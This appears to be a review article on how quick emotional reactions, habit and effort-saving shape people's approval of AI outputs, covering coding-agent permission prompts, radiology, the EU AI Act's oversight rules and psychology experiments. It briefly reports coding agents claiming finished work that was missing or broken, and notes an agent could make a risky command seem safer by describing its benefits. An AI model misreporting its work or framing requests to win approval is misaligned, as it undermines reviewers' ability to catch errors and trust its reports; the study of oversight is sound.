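# How Automatic Emotional Reactions Affect Human Review of AI Outputs, and Whether Delays, Prompts and Interface Changes Help

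## What human reviewers of AI do and what counts as an automatic emotional reaction

In human review of AI, a person approves, rejects or corrects an AI system's output before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist confirms or overrules an AI's suggested reading of a scan, or a programmer decides whether to let an AI system delete files. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define the wider activity, human oversight, as deliberate work by one or more people who monitor an AI system and intervene to reduce its risks. They judge the effectiveness of oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. A reviewer is the person who must decide about a single output.

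Reviewers often decide within seconds, which is long enough to feel that an output is good or bad but too short to examine it closely. That feeling may sometimes determine the decision, but an equally quick approval can also come from habit, a wish to save effort, or well-founded confidence in the system.

### Three review jobs

An AI coding agent writes software and can also run commands, edit files and install programs on the user's computer. It asks for approval before some of these actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which such agents help scientists run large computing jobs. At the "approve" setting, the agent edits files in the user's project folders freely, but before it writes anywhere else in the home directory, it shows the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. The designers added this rule because a write in the wrong place could change the agent's own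 permissions. The reviewer's only task here is to judge one proposed action before it happens, often from a line of text.

Accepting or overriding a recommendation is a different job, because the reviewer usually has evidence of their own. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), published by the European Data Protection Supervisor, the data protection authority for EU institutions, describes a 2023 experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with an AI system's suggested score on the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. Although the radiologists could check the score against the image, their accuracy fell significantly when the score was wrong, even among those with more experience.

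The remaining job is checking finished work. For example, a coding agent reports that it has completed a new feature and submits changes to a dozen files. The developer reads the diff, a list of every line added or removed, and decides whether to accept the changes into the product. For *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 51% found it difficult to spot problems in plausible-looking code, and 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with what agents write. Four in ten often encountered agents that claimed to have finished when parts of the work were missing or broken.

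People who review carefully in one of these jobs may not do so in another. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all generated code also said they often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure for the other developers was 67%, and the difference could be due to chance. These are self-reports, and the survey did not measure what anyone felt when approving an action. Still, a finding about one review job can't be assumed to hold for another without a new test.

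### Affect, emotion, mood and speed

Affect is the broadest term for feeling. It is a sense of good or bad, with some degree of arousal, and may be too brief or weak to count as an emotion. An emotion is a stronger episode, usually about something in particular, such as fear of losing a week's files, and it tends to bring bodily changes and an urge to act. A mood lasts longer and has no clear object, as when someone feels low all afternoon for no particular reason.

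Psychologists also sort feelings by their cause. Integral affect comes from the thing being judged, like the small jolt a developer gets from the word "delete". Incidental affect comes from something unrelated, like irritation from a bad meeting that the developer carries into the decision. The irritation contains no information about the command, but the jolt may be a decent warning, learned from once deleting the wrong thing, and an interface that suppressed it could do harm.

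An automatic response arises quickly, without intention and with little effort. Deliberate judgement means reaching a decision by examining the evidence, which takes time and effort. Automatic responses can involve little emotion, as when a fluent reader recognises a misspelt word at once. An experienced developer may recognise a routine clean-up command in the same way. Slow decisions can also be emotional, as when a reviewer who dreads blame spends ten minutes on a harmless request. Speed alone therefore does not show that a decision was emotional. To show that, a researcher has to measure the feeling, or change it and see whether the decision changes too.

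### Four explanations for a one-second approval

Suppose a developer asks an agent to tidy up a project. The agent proposes a command that deletes a folder, and the developer approves it within a second.

The developer may have approved the request because it felt fine. The work was going well and the agent's message was pleasant, so the developer may have relied on a faint good feeling instead of estimating the risk. The developer may also have approved out of habit, after approving many requests that day, or to save the effort of opening another window and reading what is in the folder. Or the developer may have had good grounds to trust this agent to handle this kind of command correctly.

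All of these end in the same click. They come apart when something about the situation changes.

| Explanation | The command looks alarming | It is the hundredth prompt | Checking becomes easier | The agent has been reliable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good feeling | Quick hesitation or refusal, even if the command is harmless | Little change, unless familiarity itself becomes pleasant | Little change | More approval, including for tasks unlike the earlier ones |
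| Habit | Approval as before, unless the prompt itself looks different | Faster approval, less reading | Little change, since the developer is not looking | No direct effect; repetition is what counts |
| Saved effort | More checking, if the stakes now seem worth the trouble | Less checking as the developer tires, more after a break | More checking | Less checking, because a check seldom turns anything up |
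| Justified trust | A check, then approval if the command proves harmless | Faster only if earlier checks came out well | A little more checking where doubt remained | Less checking for similar commands, and a return to it after a failure |

Making the check easier, for example by listing the files to be deleted in the prompt, is probably the clearest test of whether reviewers are saving effort. A safe command that looks frightening helps identify decisions based on feeling, because a developer who goes by feeling refuses it without reading it, while one with justified trust checks it and then approves. Three of the four explanations predict less scrutiny after a system has built a good record, so the common observation that people relax around a reliable system does little to show why they relax.

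Saved effort and justified trust are the hardest pair to separate, because they look the same to an observer until a command affects the wrong folder. A check is worth making when *p* × *L* is greater than *c*, where *p* is the chance that the command is harmful, *L* is the loss if it is, and *c* is the time and effort needed for a check that would catch the problem. In an invented example, if one such command in 10,000 destroys something that takes eight hours to restore, the expected loss is just under three seconds of work, and a ten-second check isn't worth making. If the folder might instead hold the only copy of 500 hours of work, the expected loss is three minutes and the developer should look. Trust is justified when the developer has evidence that *p* is low and has some idea of *L*. A developer who skips the check because it is tiresome, without considering *p* or *L*, is saving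 effort.

The evidence from developers mostly concerns unemotional explanations. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about permission requests, then surveyed 115 more. How closely people looked depended on trust, the importance of the task, time pressure and the consequences of the action. The researchers also warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue, so a tool should not treat them as a stable preference. These findings fit explanations based on trust and saved effort, and don't rule out habit. What people describe as trust could include a good feeling, but interviews and questionnaires are poorly suited to detecting a reaction that lasts half a second.

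Most of Wu and colleagues' respondents were very or extremely concerned about agents leaking secrets, but this general worry did not make them careful. Among developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The association held after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. This is evidence against the assumption that frightened users are attentive, but it doesn't show that knowing about incidents causes carelessness, and concern reported in a survey is not the same as alarm at a particular prompt.

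### Overreliance and underreliance

Overreliance means accepting an AI output that is wrong or unsafe, and underreliance means rejecting one that is correct or safe. Underreliance can cause harm even though it seems cautious. A radiologist who overrides a correct warning may miss a cancer, and a developer who keeps rejecting safe commands will soon turn off the approval prompts.

Any remedy for hasty approval should be judged on both wrong approvals and wrong refusals. Suppose a reviewer sees 100 commands, ten of them dangerous. With a plain prompt, the reviewer stops four of the ten and wrongly refuses three of the 90 safe ones. After the designers add a red warning, the reviewer stops eight of the ten but refuses 30 of the 90. The warning has made the reviewer more likely to refuse any command, but no better at telling dangerous commands from safe ones. Counting only the dangerous commands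 would miss this, because wrong approvals fell from six to two. By that measure, even a reviewer who refused everything would show no overreliance. Researchers therefore separate sensitivity (how well a reviewer tells bad outputs from good) from criterion (how ready the reviewer is to reject). Whether the warning is worth adding depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

Gaube and colleagues likewise describe appropriate reliance as intervening on erroneous outputs while trusting a system that is working well. People can fail at both at once. In *Putting a Human in the Loop*, on the Oxford Law Blogs, Daniela Sele and Marina Chugunova report an experiment from autumn 2021 in which 292 students at a Swiss technical university predicted other people's mathematics test results with the help of an estimate from a statistical model or from other humans. The students' adjustments made the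 final predictions less accurate. They were less likely to adjust badly wrong estimates than slightly wrong ones, and when they did adjust the badly wrong ones, they made smaller changes. The experiment involved only students and a simple model, and the researchers did not record the students' feelings.

### Why law and policy depend on review

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems, which *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes as including systems in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. Under the European Commission's *Article 14* text, a provider must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively, override its output and stop it. Paragraph 4(b) adds that the overseers must be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically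 relying or over-relying" on the system, which it calls automation bias.

That name describes a behaviour but not its cause, which could be a good feeling, habit or saved effort. The article also has no matching clause about wrongly rejecting good outputs. Requiring awareness is a modest demand if the reaction arises without intention. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the Act, by putting the burden on providers, does not adequately deal with the design and working context that cause the bias.

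These requirements are not yet binding. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, moved the start dates for the AI Act's high-risk duties, including Article 14. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU product legislation already covers. Most systems on the market before those dates will fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of high-risk systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

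The data protection supervisor's 2025 paper lists assumptions that people who write such rules tend to make: that automation doesn't affect human judgement, that operators have the authority to override, that they know what to do and have the means to do it, and that explanations help. It gives a case where each assumption failed. In Poland, employment advisers could formally override an algorithm that sorted job seekers into categories, but they had heavy workloads and little training, and some local managers forbade overrides. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, staff sent out automated debt notices without proper review because their targets rewarded volume. The emotion the paper mainly discusses is fear, when operators leave an output alone because they expect trouble if they override it and the system later turns out to have been right. Most of the failures have more mundane causes, and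 a ten-second pause before the decision would not have helped a Polish adviser whose manager forbade overrides.

### An experiment on discriminatory recommendations

The Commission's own researchers tested the hope behind Article 14 in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024), an online experiment with 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Participants chose whom to hire or lend to from each of 12 pairs of real applicants. Their pay depended on a chosen applicant's performance in an arithmetic task or repayment in a lending game. One group decided alone, another saw grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality, and a third saw grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The researchers told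 participants which system they had, and that relying on the generic one might lead them to discriminate.

The warning made no visible difference. Participants were as likely to follow the generic system, which discriminated, as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women and Germans. With the fair system, participants no longer favoured women, but the nationality bias remained. With the generic system, they tended to choose against both women and Italians.

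The professionals did not follow the AI systems closely, so automation bias is a poor description of this result. Even when one applicant's overall grade was two steps higher, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned significantly more by following either system throughout. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore conclude that participants showed algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take a machine's advice, and that they overrode the fair system to suit their own preferences. The data support the first claim better than the second, since participants' stated preferences had about as much influence with an AI system as without one.

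So the same people relied on the advice too little by the measure of money and too much by the measure of equal treatment. Which of their choices count as errors depends on the standard, and the payment scheme rewarded only one of the two. The experiment did not measure feelings, so it can't show whether a warm or uneasy reaction to the grades drove anyone's choice. In follow-up interviews, 13 of the participants saw their role as representing the company's perspective, did not express any willingness to challenge its guidelines, and wanted clearer guidance on when they were supposed to override the advice.

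## How a quick feeling becomes a judgement

Nobody recorded what the hiring and lending professionals in the European Commission's experiment felt between seeing a grade and making a choice. One common account in psychology divides that interval into steps. A person registers something, feels that it is good or bad, and takes the feeling as information about the thing. The person may then think it over, which may or may not change the answer. The developer with the delete command, for example, would see the command, have a faint sense that it is fine, take that sense to mean that the command is safe, and perhaps look again before clicking.

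Some of these steps have much better support than others. All the evidence comes from general psychology experiments, in which people judged written characters, technologies, their own lives and arithmetic puzzles, not AI outputs.

### Whether feeling comes before recognition

Zajonc (1980) argued in *Feeling and Thinking* that people can like or fear something before they know precisely what it is. Most psychologists at the time assumed that people had to identify a thing before they could like or dislike it. Zajonc thought feeling comes from a partly separate system that works alongside thought. On his account, the early feeling is crude and vague, but it can still influence the thinking that follows.

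Part of his evidence came from an experiment he had run with Kunst-Wilson. They flashed unfamiliar figures on a screen very briefly. When people later chose between an old figure and a new one, they could not say which they had seen, but they tended to prefer the old one. However, Fox and Burns ran three experiments, reported in *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, and found no extra liking for items that people had seen but did not recognise.

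The psychologist Richard Lazarus (1984), in *On the primacy of cognition*, disputed both Zajonc's conception of emotion and his reading of the evidence, and asked how broadly the term "emotion" should apply. He held that emotion depends on appraisal, a person's conscious or unconscious evaluation of what a situation means for their well-being. In *Cognition and Motivation in Emotion*, Lazarus (1991) called appraisal both necessary and sufficient for emotion. On this view, the word "delete" alarms a developer only because the developer has already taken it as a threat to some files. In reply to his critics, Zajonc said only that feeling could "at times" come before thought.

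*The Relationship of Emotion to Cognition*, a review of the dispute, attributes it largely to differing definitions. If appraisal includes rapid, unconscious sorting of things into harmful and harmless, Lazarus is right almost by definition. If it requires knowing what the thing is, experiments can test his claim.

Murphy and Zajonc (1993), in *Affect, Cognition, and Awareness*, tested how a quick feeling affects judgement by using primes, images shown just before the thing a person has to judge. They asked 32 psychology students to rate how much they liked a series of Chinese characters, from 1 to 5. A smiling or scowling face appeared before some of the characters. Half the students saw the face for one second. For the others, it appeared for 4 milliseconds, and the character followed immediately to mask it. Ten characters appeared twice, once after a smile and once after a scowl from the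 same person, so that the attractiveness of a particular face or character could not explain a difference in ratings.

Students in the four-millisecond group liked the characters more after a smile (an average of 3.46) than after a scowl (2.70). None of them reported noticing a face, and when Murphy and Zajonc later asked students to pick the flashed face out of a pair, they did no better than guessing. Among students who saw the faces for a second, the effect disappeared, and ratings were slightly lower after a smile (3.02) than after a scowl (3.28). In a further study, the researchers used large and small shapes as primes and asked how big an object each character stood for. The visible shapes strongly affected the answers, but the flashed ones had no effect. Murphy and Zajonc took this as a sign that people need less information to register good and bad than to register size.

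They attributed the one-second result to dilution. With more time, people also notice hair, skin and attractiveness, and this later impression can add to the first feeling or cancel it. If so, a longer look would help reviewers by weakening an unreliable first reaction.

Other laboratories have not reproduced the pattern. *The affective primacy hypothesis* (Kemps, Erauw and Vandierendonck, 1996) repeated the experiment with 40 students in Ghent, adding photographs of everyday scenes and two intermediate exposure times. At four milliseconds, neither faces nor scenes made a significant difference. Faces began to influence liking at 30 milliseconds and scenes at 100, and both still had an effect at one second, so a longer look did not dilute the feeling. With only ten students at each exposure time, the experiment could easily have missed a weak effect at four milliseconds, but the clear effects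 at one second are harder to reconcile with dilution. In the first experiment of *An examination of the subliminal affective priming effect* (Ogawa and Suzuki, 1998), with 34 people, visible faces also produced strong priming and flashed faces produced none.

*Affective Processing Requires Awareness* (Lähteenmäki, Hyönä and colleagues, 2015) tested the order of events more directly. Its five experiments, with 178 people, used the same pictures for two tasks, identifying what a picture showed and judging whether it was pleasant. After each trial, people rated how clearly they had seen the picture. When they reported seeing nothing, they did no better than chance at either task. When they reported seeing at least something, they were equally accurate at both tasks but identified the picture faster than they judged its pleasantness. The equal accuracy matters because Zajonc had set aside a 1909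 experiment with a similar outcome, arguing that its two tasks might not have been equally hard.

Wentura, Rohr and Kiefer (2020), in *Does Affective Processing Require Awareness?*, disputed the claim about awareness. They calculated that people in the earlier priming experiments had reported at least glimpsing a picture on 24% to 59% of the trials that had none, so the lowest ratings on the scale were not very informative. They used exposures of 20, 40 and 60 milliseconds and a different statistical analysis, and found that primes influenced people who reported no awareness of them. Lohse and Overgaard (2019), in *Emotional priming depends on the degree of conscious experience*, found no such influence from emotional faces that people said they had not seen.

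The dispute over unseen images matters little for reviewers, who can see what they are judging. It matters more whether they feel something before they understand the output, and Zajonc's strong claim that feeling can come first looks doubtful for text. Murphy and Zajonc themselves avoided emotional words as primes, because people may have to understand a word before it can affect them. For example, a developer probably has to understand the word "delete" before feeling alarmed by it.

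But understanding a command takes more than reading one of its words. Within a second, the developer can feel alarm at "delete", or ease at "clean up", without having worked out which folder the command will remove.

### Judging risk by feeling

A feeling affects a decision only if the person uses it. One way to use it is the affect heuristic, which means judging how risky or beneficial something is by how good or bad it feels. Researchers proposed it to explain why people usually rate the technologies they consider risky as less useful. There is little reason to expect real risks and benefits to follow this pattern. They may even tend to rise together, since a dangerous technology with no benefits is unlikely to survive. But if people base both ratings on one feeling, the better they feel about a technology, the safer and more useful it will seem.

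Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues tested this explanation in two ways in *The affect heuristic in judgments of risks and benefits* (2000). In the first study, they had people judge risks and benefits under time pressure, intending to limit analysis and increase reliance on feeling. The inverse link between the two judgements became stronger, as they had predicted. This result is the closest to a reviewer's situation, but it doesn't isolate the effect of feeling. Time pressure limits every kind of careful thought, so hurried people might instead rely on an unemotional rule of thumb, such as that well-made things tend to be both useful and safe.

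In the second study, Finucane and colleagues changed what people knew by giving them a short text that described either the risk or the benefit of nuclear power, natural gas or food preservatives as high or low. They then looked at how participants judged whichever of the two the text had not covered. They predicted that people who read that nuclear power is very useful would feel better about it and so judge it safer, even though the text did not mention safety, and that people who read that it is dangerous would judge it less useful. The results supported these predictions.

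Efendic, Chandrashekar and colleagues (2022), in *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial*, repeated the second study with 1,552 people in the United States and Britain. Participants rated all three technologies on ten-point scales before and after reading the texts. The inverse link appeared again and was strong, except that people who read that a technology had few benefits did not come to see it as riskier. The researchers chose this study partly because they knew of no earlier direct replication. They did not repeat the time-pressure study.

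They also point out that neither the original experiment nor the replication shows that feeling produced the link, which many people who use the idea overlook. Reasoning without emotion could have produced it too. For example, a person who reads that a power station is very safe may conclude that competent engineers run it, and so that it also produces plenty of electricity.

Whatever the mechanism, the finding suggests that an agent could make a command seem safer on an approval screen by describing it as useful, such as by promising to free up disk space, without giving any information about safety. Still, participants gave general opinions about whole technologies, with nothing at stake and no way to check them, whereas a developer can open the folder to see what the command would affect.

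Judging a risk to be small is also different from taking it. In a series of experiments with more than 1,900 participants, Alempaki and co-authors tried to change people's willingness to take risks by priming them with a positive or negative experience. The priming had no systematic effect. Participants who felt better did take more risks, and the researchers read this as an influence of general feeling, but that reading calls for caution because the priming did not change risk-taking.

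### When people discount a feeling

Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed the feelings-as-information theory to explain why people treat feelings as evidence. According to the theory, people making a judgement consult how they feel and assume the feeling is about the thing they are judging. This is usually reasonable, but it misleads them when the feeling is incidental, meaning that something else caused it. The theory also implies that people will stop using a feeling once they attribute it to another cause.

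They tested this in their 1983 paper, *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In the first experiment, 61 students vividly described a recent happy or sad event and then rated how satisfied they were with their lives. Some had reason to think the room was affecting their mood. In the second experiment, the researchers interviewed 84 people on sunny or rainy days, and drew some people's attention to the weather before asking about life satisfaction. In both experiments, people in a bad mood reported less satisfaction unless they could blame the mood on the room or the weather. People in a good mood did not adjust their ratings in this way.

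The first experiment was a demanding test because, as Schwarz and Clore (2003) later explained, they had deliberately favoured rival theories, which attribute judgements to the content of people's thoughts. Students who had just described a sad event had sad material fresh in mind, and that alone might lower their ratings. Attributing their mood to the room would not remove those memories. If the ratings recovered when students had this other explanation for their mood, the students must have been relying on the mood itself.

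Later evidence counts against the weather result. The research-methods blog Data Colada compared it with a later study by Feddersen and colleagues, which followed the same people over time and so could allow for stable differences between them. Data Colada concluded that existing data are "overwhelmingly inconsistent" with an effect of current weather on reported life satisfaction. Schwarz objected that the 1983 study was about misattribution, not weather, and the blog accepts that the wider theory may still be right. But if rain doesn't lower people's ratings, people in the second experiment had no real mood effect to discount.

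*Loss of Confidence in the Ease-of-Retrieval Paradigm* (2019), a post on the blog Replication Index, is more critical. It reports that a major attempt to replicate the paper's key finding failed, and adds that ratings of life satisfaction are too reliable for people to be basing them on their mood at the time. That objection is strong for life satisfaction, since most people have a settled opinion about it. My guess is that a reviewer might lean more on a feeling when judging a command they have never seen. The discounting effect needs a new test before anyone designs an approval screen around it.

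Very brief reactions may be impossible to discount. *Social Anxiety Modulates Subliminal Affective Priming* describes an earlier experiment in which researchers warned participants that their feelings might mislead their ratings of Chinese characters. Briefly flashed faces influenced the ratings anyway. In another experiment, a long series of unseen smiling faces changed people's liking for the characters without changing the mood they reported. Perhaps the faces produced no conscious feeling for participants to notice and set aside. It is much harder for a reviewer to allow for a moment of ease at a politely worded request than for a bad meeting they remember.

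### Whether second thoughts correct the first answer

In the best-known account of human reasoning, fast thinking produces an answer and slow thinking catches the mistakes. The usual example is a puzzle: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Ten cents comes to mind at once, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The right answer is five cents. According to this corrective view, people who answer correctly first think of ten cents and then work out that it is wrong.

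Valerie Thompson, Bence Bago, Wim De Neys and others tested this by asking people to answer the same problem twice, first immediately and then after as much thought as they wanted. To limit deliberation before the first answer, researchers typically impose a tight deadline, a second mental task, or both. Bago and De Neys reported four such experiments in *Fast logic?* and seven studies of the bat-and-ball problem in *The Smart System 1* (2019). According to *Reasoning and cognitive control fast and slow*, the main finding of this research is that correct final answers were infrequent, but in many of these cases the person had already given the correct answer under pressure. Researchers still disagree about whether this happened in most of these cases.

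These puzzles arouse little emotion, so the studies are about quick thinking rather than feeling. They give reason to doubt that fast answers are worse. An experienced developer who immediately refuses a dangerous command may have recognised the problem, just as someone good with equations may see straight away that the answer is five cents. A delay would then gain nothing, and it would do harm if the developer changed a right answer to a wrong one.

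Suppose a reviewer's first answer is wrong in a fraction *w* of cases, and rethinking corrects a fraction *r* of the wrong answers but changes a fraction *s* of the right answers to wrong ones. The share of correct decisions then changes by *w* × *r* − (1 − *w*) × *s*. To take invented figures, if *w* is 10%, *r* is 20% and *s* is 2%, the gain is 0.020 − 0.018 = 0.002, or one more correct decision in every 500. If rethinking corrected half of the wrong answers instead, the gain would be sixteen times as large.

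In the two-response studies, most people who began with a wrong answer must also have ended with one, even with unlimited time, because correct final answers were infrequent and many of them had been correct from the start. *Second-guess* (Bago, Raoelison and De Neys, 2019) notes that earlier studies suggest people who give the tempting wrong answer can often detect that something about it is questionable. Such a doubt does little good unless the person also knows how to work out the right answer and makes the effort to do so.

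Worse, people may use the extra time to defend their first answer. In his 1980 article, Zajonc claimed that people mostly use the information they gather about their options to justify a choice afterwards, and that "I decided in favor of X" often means no more than "I liked X". He also quoted the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had observed that people trying to remember something often start with an attitude towards it and then construct a memory that justifies that attitude. Zajonc did not support his own claim about choices with an experiment.

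Somewhat better evidence comes from a 2014 study by Siegrist and Sütterlin, which Efendic and colleagues describe. People judged nuclear power more harshly than solar power because they felt worse about it, and those feelings influenced how they interpreted new information. If a first feeling affects how people interpret evidence, studying the evidence for longer may only make them more confident.

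The failure to correct wrong answers in the puzzle studies fits this explanation and others equally well. People may have stopped thinking once they had an answer, to save effort, or they may have tried to solve the problem and failed. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need to record what people did with the extra time. People justifying an answer should grow more confident and produce more reasons for it without becoming more accurate, while people saving effort should do very little.

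### What a wrong approval would require

Suppose the developer approves the command and it deletes the wrong folder. For a quick feeling to have caused this mistake, the developer must first have felt better about the command than its risk warranted. The agent's wording may have been reassuring, or the developer may have been in a good mood for an unrelated reason. A dull-looking command could have the same effect if the developer took feeling no alarm as a sign of safety, though none of the experiments above tested that.

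The developer must then have treated the feeling as information about the command. Replicated work on technologies makes this plausible, since people who learn that something is useful also tend to judge it safer, but it doesn't establish that feeling is the link. A developer who noticed that the good mood came from somewhere else might have set it aside. Schwarz and Clore's happy participants didn't set theirs aside. If that result holds up, it is a reason to worry more about ease than alarm as a source of wrong approvals when the feeling comes from something other than the command.

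The feeling must also have affected the decision. A developer who would have clicked anyway, whether out of habit, to save effort or because their trust was justified, may have felt at ease without that feeling causing the click.

Second thoughts must also have failed to prevent the mistake. The developer may have had none, or may have looked again and found reasons to approve. Or the developer may have had doubts but no practical way to see what was in the folder, in which case a longer pause would not have saved the folder.

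## How quick reactions and review errors are measured

To show that a quick feeling led a developer to approve the wrong command, a researcher would need to record the feeling at about the moment of the decision and know that the approval was a mistake. No single method does both, because most measures of feeling are too slow for a one-second decision or can't separate a pleasant reaction from an unpleasant one, and an error count doesn't show what the reviewer felt.

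### Recording the reaction

| Measure | What it records | Speed | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-report scale | A person's rating of how good, bad or tense they feel | Several seconds per rating | A reaction too brief or faint to notice |
| Skin conductance | Sweat-gland activity, usually at the fingers | Starts one to three seconds after an event | Whether the feeling is good or bad |
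| Facial coding | Movement of the muscles used in smiling, frowning and so on | About half a second with electrodes on the face, often longer on video | Whether a feeling caused the expression |
| Brain potentials | Small voltage changes at the scalp, averaged over many trials | Milliseconds | Which feeling, if any, accompanies the change |
| Implicit association test | How fast people sort words and pictures that share a key | Minutes for one score | A reaction to a particular output |
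| Response time | The time between seeing an output and clicking | Milliseconds | Why the decision was fast |
| Two-response procedure | A hurried answer, then a considered one | A few seconds for the first answer | Whether a feeling produced the first answer |

Ratings are the most direct way to learn whether a feeling was pleasant, but they are hard to time. Asking the developer to rate the feeling before deciding draws attention to it, and Schwarz and Clore's theory implies that people may stop relying on a feeling once they think about its source. If the rating comes afterwards, the decision can influence it, because someone who has just approved a command has a reason to report that it felt fine.

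Skin conductance doesn't depend on what people are willing or able to report. However, a developer who approves a command within a second has usually clicked before the skin response begins. The response may still appear after the click if several seconds pass before the next command. Even then, it indicates only arousal, which can come from alarm, pleasure or hard thinking. Researchers also use skin conductance to gauge mental workload.

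Facial expressions can show whether a reaction is pleasant or unpleasant, but people also make them for other reasons. In the experiment in *The face value of feedback*, participants learned by trial and error which expression to show each of several faces to avoid punishment. The researchers also had to account for people's tendency to copy the expressions they see. A developer alone at a screen has nobody to copy or please, but may still frown from concentrating.

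The implicit association test infers people's feelings from how quickly they sort pictures and words with two keys, rather than by asking them. It relies on the assumption that people are faster when things they associate share a key. Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues (2022), in *Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence*, gave such a test to 829 people recruited online. The pictures showed AI and humans doing the same jobs, such as a drone and a courier delivering pizza. In one block of trials, AI shared a key with unpleasant words and humans with pleasant ones. Another block reversed the pairing.

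The score is the difference in average response time between the two blocks, divided by the spread of the response times. For example, a person who averages 900 milliseconds when AI shares a key with pleasant words and 750 when it shares one with unpleasant words, with a spread of 300, scores 0.5. Fietta and colleagues counted any score above 0.2 as a negative attitude to AI. By that standard, 77% of participants had a negative attitude, although 70% said their opinion of AI was positive.

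These results need not conflict, because the test compared AI with humans, while the question was about AI alone. Someone who likes AI but likes people more could produce both. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the two measures should have matched more closely. They collected the data in late 2020 and early 2021, before chatbots were widely used, and did not test whether the test score predicts how readily people accept AI advice.

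Response times and the two-response procedure measure the decision itself. A fast click alone is consistent with all four explanations for a one-second approval. The two-response procedure, used for the bat-and-ball puzzle, also records whether people correct a wrong first answer or abandon a right one when they reconsider. For approvals, a researcher could require a decision within two seconds and then let the reviewer reconsider. The deadline would limit deliberation but not eliminate it, and reviewers may feel committed to their first answer. Comparing their final answers with those of a group that answers only once would show whether this commitment affects them.

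### Brain responses to an AI that disagrees

Only brain potentials are fast enough to track a reaction as it develops. Researchers record them with electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) and average the signal over many trials because background activity obscures the response to any single event.

Roeder, Hoyte and colleagues (2025), in *Distinct brain mechanisms support trust violations, belief integration, and bias*, recorded EEG from 34 people as they judged whether photographs of faces were real or AI-generated. Each person completed 560 trials. About 300 milliseconds after each answer, a robot icon appeared in a colour that supposedly showed an AI system's verdict. The researchers used no such system and instead programmed the icon to agree with the participant 75% of the time and disagree the other 25%, whatever the photograph showed.

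The response to disagreement differed from the response to agreement. The difference was negative at first, peaking at −1.34 microvolts 292 milliseconds after the icon appeared (the N2). It then became positive, with peaks of 1.83 microvolts at 460 milliseconds (the P3a) and 3.08 microvolts at 700 milliseconds (the P3b). The evidence for the P3a difference is weaker because its 95% interval, −0.15 to 4.19, includes zero. The timing is also less exact than these peaks suggest, because the broadest statistical test marked a difference that began 176 milliseconds before the icon appeared, when nobody could have known whether it would show agreement.

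Roeder and colleagues interpret the sequence as a sign that participants detect a conflict, turn their attention to it and update what they hold in memory. They describe disagreement as a violation of expectation, and compare their task to an "oddball" experiment, in which a rare item interrupts a series of common ones. Oddball experiments produce similar waves even when the rare item is just a different tone. Disagreement was always rarer than agreement in this task, so its rarity alone could explain much of the response. Testing a second group with an icon that disagreed 75% of the time would help separate the effect of disagreement from that of rarity.

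The waves also don't show whether participants felt annoyed, amused or nothing at all. The researchers report no measure of feeling to compare them with, though they asked about feelings in interviews afterwards and planned to add the answers to a revised version. The icon appeared after participants had given an answer they could not change, so their feelings about the disagreement could not have affected that answer.

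Participants also rated the AI's reliability after every 28 trials. Changes in these ratings were associated with brain activity about half a second before the icon appeared, while participants were still looking at the face. The researchers had tentatively expected a link with the later response to the icon. They suggest that participants may have judged the AI partly by their confidence in their own answers. The association came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs a separate test.

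The journal eLife published the study in December 2025 with an assessment by its editors, who called the work useful but the theoretical framework and experimental design "incomplete". They considered the task structure and the use of feedback too unclear to interpret the results confidently. The reviewers pointed out that participants' accuracy was close to the 50% expected from guessing and that the disagreements contained no information about the right answer. They also noted that the study had no condition without AI, so the responses could be reactions to any uncertain feedback. Roeder and colleagues replied that participants believed in the AI and took the task seriously. That would address the concern that participants pressed buttons at random, but not the lack of a condition without AI for comparison.

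### Scoring approvals and refusals

To score a reviewer's errors, researchers need to know which outputs are bad. They often plant outputs with known errors among good ones and count how many bad and good outputs the reviewer rejects. Gaube and colleagues likewise treat monitoring an AI system as a signal detection task, in which a person looks for cues that something is wrong.

Call the rejection of a bad output a hit, and the rejection of a good one a false alarm. If *H* is the share of bad outputs that the reviewer rejects and *F* is the share of good ones, then sensitivity and criterion are:

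d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*)

c = −½[z(*H*) + z(*F*)]

The function z( ) converts a share into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. A higher d′ means the reviewer is better at separating bad outputs from good ones. A negative c means the reviewer leans toward rejecting outputs, and a positive c means the reviewer leans toward approving them.

In the earlier example, the red warning led the reviewer to stop 80% of dangerous commands, up from 40%, and to refuse 33% of safe ones, up from 3%. As a result, d′ fell from 1.58 to 1.27 and c fell from 1.04 to −0.21.

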